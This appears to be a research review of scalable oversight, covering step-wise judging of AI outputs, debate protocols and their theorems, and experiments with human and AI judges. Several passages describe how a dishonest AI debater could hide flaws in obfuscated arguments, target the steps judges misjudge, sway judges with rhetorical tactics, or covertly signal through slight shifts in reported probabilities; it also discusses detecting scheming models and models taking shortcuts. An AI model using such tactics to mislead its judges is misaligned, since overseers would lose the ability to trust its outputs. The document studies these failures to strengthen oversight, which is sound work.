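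The researchers set both thresholds to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the catch rate rose from 38% with whole-solution votes to 70% with second looks. On research-level problems, it rose from 36% to 58%. Training the model that took the second look raised the second-look rates to 90% and 62%. The catch rates for both methods are probably a little high because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same solutions they scored.

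More votes on the whole solution didn't close the gap. With roughly equal compute, whole-solution voting caught 41% of the flawed Putnam solutions, while the best version with untrained second looks caught 86%. Rejecting a solution whenever any one of 16 whole-solution judgments found it flawed did worse still. On both the Putnam and the research problems, this rule exceeded even a 10% limit on the share of valid solutions rejected.

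The second look worked because a specific suspected error is easier to judge than a whole solution. On the research-level problems, the model's AUROC was 0.90 when it judged suspected errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions. But the 0.90 covers only errors that the first reader raised, and a flaw that the first reader misses never gets a second look. Dividing the work this way can also help human experts. Nie and colleagues used stronger models to find mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which might have taken them substantial effort to find themselves. The papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

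### Judging steps against judging the whole

AI judges also did better when scoring parts rather than wholes in an experiment with research agents, which search for information and write reports. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted a single flaw in an agent's record of its work or in its final report. Judges scored the flawed and original versions separately, and succeeded if they gave the original a higher score. On flaws in the agents' reasoning, GPT-5.4 succeeded 37% of the time when it scored whole records and 56% when it scored individual steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 24% and 55% of the time. Judges did better when scoring parts in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 34 percentage points.

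These success rates can't be compared with 50%, because a tie counted as a failure. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning flaws when it scored whole records, presumably because it nearly always gave both versions the same score. One bad step may not change the overall score of a long record, so some of the gain from scoring parts could come from fewer ties. The success rates also leave out any false alarms on the sound steps. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is has to check every step, so false alarms add up.

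*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step checking did slightly worse than checking complete solutions when false alarms were counted. Eight AI judges checked 237 model-written solutions to physics questions, 107 of which contained an error. The judges saw either the complete solution or one step at a time, and an objection to any step counted as an objection to the whole solution. Their score was the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound solutions passed, so a judge at chance would score 50%. The judges averaged 63.7% on complete solutions and 61.4% step by step. One weak judge objected to about 82% of the sound solutions when it saw them step by step. A false alarm rate of 16% per step would produce that result on a ten-step solution.

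The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, because the step-by-step judges couldn't see later steps. They also missed more of the flawed solutions (42% versus 38%), which extra false alarms can't explain. Nie and colleagues avoided this loss of context by showing the whole solution alongside each part.

However, judges who can see the whole output may be swayed by its conclusion if they believe it is right. In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the judges that a solution's wrong final answer was correct. In 177 cases, the judge had previously identified the exact step where the solution first went wrong. The judges passed the solution in 98 of these cases after being told the answer was correct, but in only two when they saw the true answer instead. A developer should therefore avoid telling anyone who checks a step that others have already accepted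 the conclusion.

Dividing the work has had mixed results with human judges. In a study by He and colleagues, 233 people checked compound claims with advice from an AI, either all at once or one fact at a time. Checking the facts separately didn't improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the AI's advice was misleading. People did worse when asked to consider how useful each supporting document was, possibly because this overloaded them. People may also check less if an AI fills in the parts it is confident about, as in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

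The way the steps are displayed also affects how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people AI reasoning in six formats. They preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into subproblems, but found planted errors better in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact faulty step 85% of the time with an interactive graph of the reasoning and 66% of the time with plain text.

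### Flaws that lie in no single part

Judges can approve every part of an output and still miss what it leaves out. The errors that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed were omissions, such as a missing statement about pre-registration. A list of the paper's parts would contain no item about pre-registration for a judge to reject.

Wang and colleagues' judges did notice omitted evidence and incomplete coverage better when they scored parts, but the researchers had created these omissions by editing one passage, so the judges still had a passage to mark down. If a report leaves out an entire topic, there may be no such passage. One solution is to draw up the list from the task as well as from the output. Ghafouri's rule-based program found every skipped laboratory test because it had a list of what the agent should have done.

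A wrong framing is harder to write as a checklist item. Each paragraph of a report can be accurate and well sourced while the report answers a different question from the one the user asked. The earlier subtasks had the same fault, since they were about gardening when they should have been about whether an AI was being deceptive. Wang and colleagues found that judges were better at noticing shallow reflection and off-topic work when they scored the output as a whole. Judges therefore need at least one question about the whole output, such as whether it answers what the user asked.

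A solution can also reach the right answer by a method that avoids what the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a model that had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, then tried nearby primes until six multiplied to the right number. They count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. They argue that checking each step can miss such cases, since every step may be valid.

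Whether this is a flaw depends on how the answer will be used. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves that these six are correct. That is enough for someone who just needs the primes, but someone who takes the answer as evidence that the model can do number theory will be misled. Other shortcuts leave the answer unsupported. For example, a model may check a formula in three cases and conclude that it always holds. The formula can be wrong even if it holds in all three cases, and a judge checking the parts will notice the gap only if the list includes the inference from the cases to the conclusion.

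To measure how common shortcuts are, Ren and colleagues had specialists in mathematics, physics and chemistry label 300 solutions, then built a detector from the votes of up to three AI judges. The detector caught 61% of the shortcuts the specialists had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. It did best in mathematics, where it caught 76% of shortcuts, and worst in chemistry, where it caught 44%. It flagged between 8% and 44% of the answers marked correct on contest and frontier problems, depending on the model.

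These percentages are best read as rough estimates. The researchers treat them as minimums because the detector missed shortcuts more often than it raised false alarms. But if its error rates were the same everywhere, it would overcount shortcuts wherever they made up less than about 30% of solutions. It must raise fewer false alarms on easy problems, though, because it flagged only 2% of solutions there.

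### Parts that still need an expert

Some parts are almost as hard to judge as the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer who wants to know whether a new model is *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). Splitting up the evidence produces some simple questions, such as whether the code for an experiment ran correctly, and some harder ones, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the new model. Experts may disagree about that relevance, and misjudging it could invalidate any conclusion that relies on the experiment.

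They say it is an open question whether, in safety research, the parts are easier to judge than the whole, as decomposition requires. The 20-step example suggests that the parts may need to be much easier. A judge with a 70% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate on single steps has a d′ of 2.2 on those steps, but only 0.8 on the whole argument. If the flaw lies in a step on which the judge is at chance, the developer rejects the flawed argument no more often than a sound one, however well the judge does on the other 19. Developers should therefore plant flaws in the parts that need judgement as well as in the routine ones, and report the catch rate for each separately.

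Dividing the work by field instead of by step may help when no single expert can judge an output. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a way to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such labels, which rule out an answer without supplying the right one. The specialists must still be better than chance at ruling answers out.

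### Evidence with a common source of error

Judges can rule correctly on every part of an output and still reach a wrong conclusion about the whole. In a proof, every step has to hold, so combining the rulings is simple. A judgement about whether a model is safe usually rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and their combined weight depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to handle this. Their example is ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption.

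This can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which had an 80% chance of occurring if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model is as likely as a safe one to produce reassuring results. Allowing for that possibility, the probability of scheming is about 9% after the ten papers, and more papers based on the theory cannot bring it below 9%. A judge could assess each paper correctly and still overlook their shared reliance on the theory.

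If the developer knows about the shared assumption, they can list it as a separate part, and a judge can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Specialists in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have proposed mapping such dependencies in a diagram called a Bayesian belief network. Neither approach helps with an assumption that nobody has noticed. AI-written research may contain more of these unnoticed assumptions, because the models that produce it share training data and sometimes weights. Checking pairs of papers for connections isn't enough either, because a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are.

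A developer could rely on fewer pieces of evidence, leaving fewer connections to miss. But if a model selects the most important papers, the developer has to trust its selection, which may be as hard to judge as the original body of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well models predict sets of correlated events, which would directly measure whether they can combine such evidence.

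## How debate is meant to work, and what it requires of the judge

A judge who checks all 20 steps of an argument will reject most sound arguments unless the judge very rarely mistakes a sound step for a flawed one. In debate, a second AI system picks the step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Each system answers a question, then they take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner by as much as it penalizes the loser. Both systems can give the same answer, so the rules never force either to defend a false one. After training, the developer can use the answers without running the debate.

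Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the third statement would have chosen Alaska. The debate should continue until neither side has anything left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier. Alice and Bob never discuss beaches or summer temperatures, because a debater who changes the subject concedes the point.

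Debate depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### How a short debate can settle a long argument

There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169, and the judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers 95 below 500 and 74 above. The judge confirms these add up to 169. Bob, the opposing debater, knows the upper half contains only 73, so he disputes that half and Alice has to split it again. After about ten splits, Alice is left claiming that one number, say 527, is prime. The judge finds that it is divisible by 17, so Alice loses. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the same debate would take only about 330 splits.

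Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to show how far debate can extend the range of questions a judge can answer. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can solve in polynomial time. If one AI proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions it can check in that time. A second AI that attacks the solution extends the range again, and so does each further turn. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes finding the best move in Go with a limit on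 turns.

The theorem applies to debaters who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and its proposers call it an analogy. It also requires a judge who gets the last step right. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who can't tell whether 527 is prime would still be guessing after ten splits.

### What the judge has to do

The last step can be simple and still contain words the judge doesn't know. A dispute over a proof thousands of pages long might come down to one inference: "Forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, so the free functor is unique." If both debaters accept the premises, a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this example. They don't know how well people check logic in unfamiliar terms,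 or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

The judge also has to set aside prior beliefs. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. A debate that follows one line of argument may also rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. A debater who makes one convincing point and one misleading point should lose if the opponent exposes the misleading one, though this rule may feel unnatural. Without it, the opponent would have to answer everything and the debate would no longer be short. When the evidence is uncertain, debaters have to say how confident they are in each point, so a weak point counts against them only if they overstated it.

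The developer can easily detect one kind of failure by asking judges for their opinions after each statement. If their opinions still swing back and forth at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question. Stable opinions are weaker evidence of success, since judges can settle on the wrong answer.

In a first test, the researchers used an image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, one argued for the right label and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of digits, far above the 10% expected from guessing. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The honest program had a large advantage that it wouldn't have in a debate in words, because its opponent couldn't fake a pixel. When the dishonest program won, it was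 mostly by passing other digits off as 8s or 9s. The rules probably caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the prime-counting debate by knowing how many primes each half contained. No real system could know that for 100-digit numbers. In 2020, Beth Barnes called the resulting difficulty the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it with a feasible amount of computing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments emerged in earlier experiments without anyone setting out to produce them.

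Their example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. Bob has run the quick test and knows that at least one of these ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on this being infeasible. Bob can only pick a range at random, and Alice then splits that range into ten more. If one claim in ten is false each time, three rounds of guessing lead to a false final claim only once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins.

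The judge can't solve this by siding with whoever says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. Obfuscation is therefore a problem even for judges who are good at evaluating single steps, since nobody shows them the flawed step.

### Writing out the whole argument

One repair, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to have Alice write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments also doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

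Debate can be extended to questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study for a methodological flaw. She estimates a 75% chance that a person would call the flaw clear. If Bob disputes this estimate, the developer asks human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them call the flaw clear.

The number of ratings the proof requires doesn't grow, but it can still be very large, because small errors in Alice's estimates can add up over a long argument. Even when a shift in people's answers moves the conclusion by no more than the same amount, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of one disputed step. A developer would use far fewer in practice, but would lose the proof's guarantee.

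Writing the explanation is the greater burden. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an explanation people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

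*Prover-estimator debate*, the repair that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, returns to splitting claims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the chosen part until a person judges the final claim. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward in proportion to its size.

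In the ten-range example, suppose that one of Alice's ten claims is false but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw the same way again, Bob's error in the next round shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find suitable probabilities using somewhat more computation than Alice.

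The drawback is that Bob can also use small doubts to defeat a correct argument. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its steps, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Bob then gives every step a 95% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all. To rule this out, Alice's argument has to be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

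P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

For the 20-step argument, ρ is 20, because 5% doubt about each step can add up to 100% doubt about the conclusion. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. Alice may lose with a correct argument if it isn't stable enough, but this doesn't help false arguments win. The protocol then rejects some true answers, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Many mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, so the researchers suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical parts and debate for the rest.

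The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors. The corrected theorem, in a July 2026 revision, still has limits. It shows that training rewards Alice for being right on most questions, but not that each debate ends correctly. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to let Bob adapt to whatever Alice does. The theorem's bound on Bob's computing grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion, so each split must have few parts.

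### Rejecting arguments that one error could overturn

Four of the same researchers have since removed most of these limits. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. Bob first checks how few errors would overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter more, so he never has to know which part is false. Alice then has to defend the part he picked in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge decides whether the final claim is true.

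Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 90 papers support it, and Alice says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60. If Bob checks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one. Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One misreported paper is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check has only a 1/50 chance of finding it. To be certain, Bob would have to check all 50. In the protocol, sensitivity is the inverse of these probabilities, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. This is the same quantity as ρ, the stability in prover-estimator debate.

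With sensitivity ρ and d rounds of splitting, each run exposes a false answer with probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. At sensitivity 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64. The developer repeats the debate to raise the odds:

1 − (63/64)¹⁹⁰ ≈ 95%.

About 190 runs catch 95% of false answers, and each run ends with one human judgment. Checking the full argument would take far more judgments, because it has 729,000 final claims if every claim splits into 90 parts. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question.

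Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If an argument has a sensitivity of 4 at every split, three levels of splits and no repeated final claims, Bob and the judge must together look up at least 58 human answers to be right 95% of the time. The proof treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. A protocol could do better if the judgments had some known mathematical structure, but it's hard to see what structure human opinions would have. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers an alternative that needs only one AI. One version also requires that a small share of wrong answers can't change the result.

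### When the judge is sometimes wrong

All these theorems model the judge as an *oracle*, whose answers are correct by definition. In the version with raters, the correct answer is the share of people who would agree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the real oracle "is likely to be flawed" and left open what happens when it answers some questions incorrectly.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter in the protocol of Li and colleagues. An honest Alice never loses when the judge is perfect, so a single loss in 190 runs counts as proof of a false answer. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an honest Alice loses at least once is

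1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 85%.

A judge who is right about 99% of true claims would therefore reject 85% of honest arguments. To keep that figure to 5%, the judge could wrongly reject no more than about one true claim in 3,700. Wrongly accepting false claims does much less damage. If the judge misses 30% of false final claims, again independently, the number of runs needed rises only from about 190 to 270.

The developer could tolerate some losses and compare their rate with the judge's usual false alarm rate. If the judge rejects false final claims with probability c and true ones with probability f, a false answer loses more often than an honest one by at least

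(c − f) / ρᵈ.

If the judge missed no flaws and had a 1% false alarm rate, honest arguments would lose 1% of runs and false ones at least 2.5%. Telling these apart with a 5% error rate in each direction takes about 800 runs. For the judge in the 20-step example, who catches 70% of flaws and has a 5% false alarm rate, it takes about 5,400. When c equals f, honest and false arguments lose equally often, so no number of runs can tell them apart. Debate changes the question the judge has to answer, but the judge must still answer it better than chance. The developer also has to measure c and f on final claims from real debates, since accuracy on whole outputs is little help in estimating either.

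These figures assume that the judge's errors are spread evenly, but training rewards debaters for finding the steps the judge gets wrong. In the 20-step example, suppose Bob has to object to one step of a sound argument. If Bob chooses at random, the judge wrongly rejects the argument 5% of the time. If Bob can predict the judge's mistakes, Bob wins whenever the judge would reject any of the 20 steps. This happens 64% of the time, the same false alarm rate as when the judge checked every step. A dishonest Alice can likewise put flaws where the judge won't notice them. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem in AI-written research generally, because optimisation leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

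Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a rule that allows for some wrong judgments. Bob may overrule the judge on a small share of all possible questions, say 1%. If both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors on any 1% of questions. It is hard to choose the set of questions over which to measure the 1%. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but on most of the strange questions that trained debaters bring them. The developer can see which questions the debaters raise, but needs trusted answers to some of them to find out how often the judge is wrong.

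In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list reliable human answers among the assumptions that any safety argument based on debate would need. They limit their sketch to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, where they expect people to have fewer systematic biases. Even with those limits, they don't think a strong argument is possible yet.

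### A right verdict from a slanted transcript

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can prove that it is with evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Every statement may be true and the verdict correct, but the judge now has a view about the cause that nobody has tested. Her opponent, Bob, gains nothing by objecting, because the debate is only about whether the bridge is unsafe.

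Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this in the doubly-efficient protocol, where Alice reports a probability at each step. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, so Alice can shift every report slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes or no. They proved that the information conveyed grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift, while Alice's chance of winning barely changes. With the protocol's published constants, they guarantee that Alice still wins about as often only for shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, so signalling one yes or no would take on the order of millions of steps. The theorem doesn't cover misleading a judge by choosing which evidence to present, as in the bridge example, which could take only a few sentences.

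Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports as well as any single one. Because random errors cancel out over many steps, checking 100 steps together can reveal a consistent slant about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step. Checking a longer stretch takes the judge more work. This test can't detect a slant that comes from presenting true evidence selectively. To look for that, a developer could ask judges after the debate about a related question that wasn't in dispute, such as what damaged the bridge. The developer could then compare their answers with those of judges who read a different debate with the same verdict.

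## How debate has performed with human and AI judges

Most experiments have tested a looser kind of debate than the protocols with theoretical guarantees. Two debaters argue for opposite answers over a few turns, and the judge reads the whole exchange instead of ruling on a single final step. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

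Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text but hid it from the judges, who did better with a debate than with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models judge questions about hidden texts. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic problems, where judges saw the same material as the debaters. On these problems, debate had little advantage over having judges answer directly, and sometimes made them less accurate.

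A judge who can't see the text starts near chance because they lack the necessary facts, which a debater can supply by quoting the right passage. In oversight, the judge can usually read the whole output but can't tell whether it is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. Michael and colleagues' judges also had no strong opinion before the debate, so their results can't show whether debate corrects false beliefs.

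### Correcting false beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten scientific and technological developments. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. In the debate conditions, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy argued for one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the people held the false general belief at the start.

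Among the 92 people behind the main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group's low starting point makes its improvement hard to interpret. If the debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, which could account for 8.7 points of the 16.3-point gain. The other 7.6 points could be luck, because with 92 people the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%.

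Two other groups read the same kind of debate and chose again before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6% (95% interval 53% to 64%). They started at about chance, so a return to guessing can't explain the rise. Of the people who had been wrong, 35% switched to the right answer, while only 16% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. These shares should have been about the same if the debaters had been equally persuasive for true and false statements.

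| General belief before the debate | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, main group | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| True, main group | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| False, all three groups | 143 | 28% | 44% |
| True, all three groups | 181 | 65% | 70% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting false beliefs, but people who started with the false general belief were still wrong more often than right. If judges' errors were independent and each judge was right 58.6% of the time, the majority vote of a group of about 33 judges would be right 84% of the time.

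The truthful debaters often had facts that people could recognise. In a debate about American aviation policy in the 1970s, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The researchers made each debater argue in line with the matching general belief, so its opponent had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft. A dishonest debater free to choose its own argument could tell a smaller lie that is harder to catch.

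The correction may also not extend beyond the question debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. No domain expert checked the statements, and one of the general beliefs that the researchers counted as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is open to dispute.

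### Voting after a debate

Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining people's verdicts after a debate improved accuracy. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. A vote that gave more weight to confident people was right in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest figure for human judges in the study. But after the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, which is very weak evidence that weighting helps.

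The majority vote did about as well as independent errors would predict. If each person is right with probability p = 0.586, a majority of three is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p) ≈ 63%.

But the average combines groups with very different results. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the false one. Adding more people with the same misconception would probably lower the second figure.

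Talking to each other after the debate didn't make judges more accurate. In groups that talked, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Developers should therefore collect verdicts before judges talk to each other.

People's confidence was useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Of those who reported a confidence of at least 85 after the debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same analysis. Only 28% of the verdicts met this threshold, so a developer would need another way to judge the remaining outputs.

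### Winning by style

Debaters can also influence judges through how they present an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had access to the story, but the 369 human judges read only the debate.

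In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a bias in the judge. That side might use unnecessary jargon, commit logical fallacies, argue at greater length, or keep returning to a fact from the opening so that the judge would weigh everything else against it. The researchers assigned each tactic to the truthful side as often as to the other.

On average, the tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No tactic had a significant effect by itself. Greater length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the longer arguments also contained an extra reason with supporting facts, so some judges may have been responding to the additional evidence.

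The researchers had selected the debates for this effect, using six AI models to judge each manipulated debate and its plain counterpart. They regenerated the manipulated debate unless at least one model shifted towards the side using the tactic and none shifted away. The 8.6 points are therefore a poor estimate of how much rhetoric matters in an ordinary debate, but they are more relevant to a debater that practises on AI judges before facing people.

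The judges were right about 51% of the time in the plain debates and 52% in the manipulated ones, so they were close to chance even without the tactics. The 29% to 72% range across stories mentioned earlier comes from the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed. The false accusations were hard to reject because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery most suspected.

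Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, and the truthful side spoke first for the two stories where people did best. With only four stories, the difference could come from the stories rather than the order. A developer can avoid this problem by running each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

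Recognising a tactic didn't make judges more accurate. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But their accuracy was 52%, against 51% for the others. The manipulated side was truthful in half the debates, so distrusting it was as likely to cause an error as to prevent one. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, so developers can't assume that confidence predicts accuracy just because it did in the science debates.

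### AI judges and better critics

Carro and colleagues' AI judges could already recall many of the facts, so they had less to gain from debate than people did. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite significant. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't significantly improve on their pre-debate accuracy.

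The researchers also instructed some AI judges to adopt a false belief before the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint, but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some of these results may reflect how the models balanced conflicting instructions.

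*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that judges' success in debates rose with their general capability, while debaters' success stayed flat as they became more capable.

Elasky and colleagues tested a format in which no model has to defend an assigned answer. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which sees the full problem and solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this format with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. Open consultancy is harder to beat than consultancy with assigned answers. If a consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be right only half the time.

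The experiments covered three pairs of models on programming problems and two on visual logic puzzles. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three comparisons on mathematics problems. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 in all eight comparisons.

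| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
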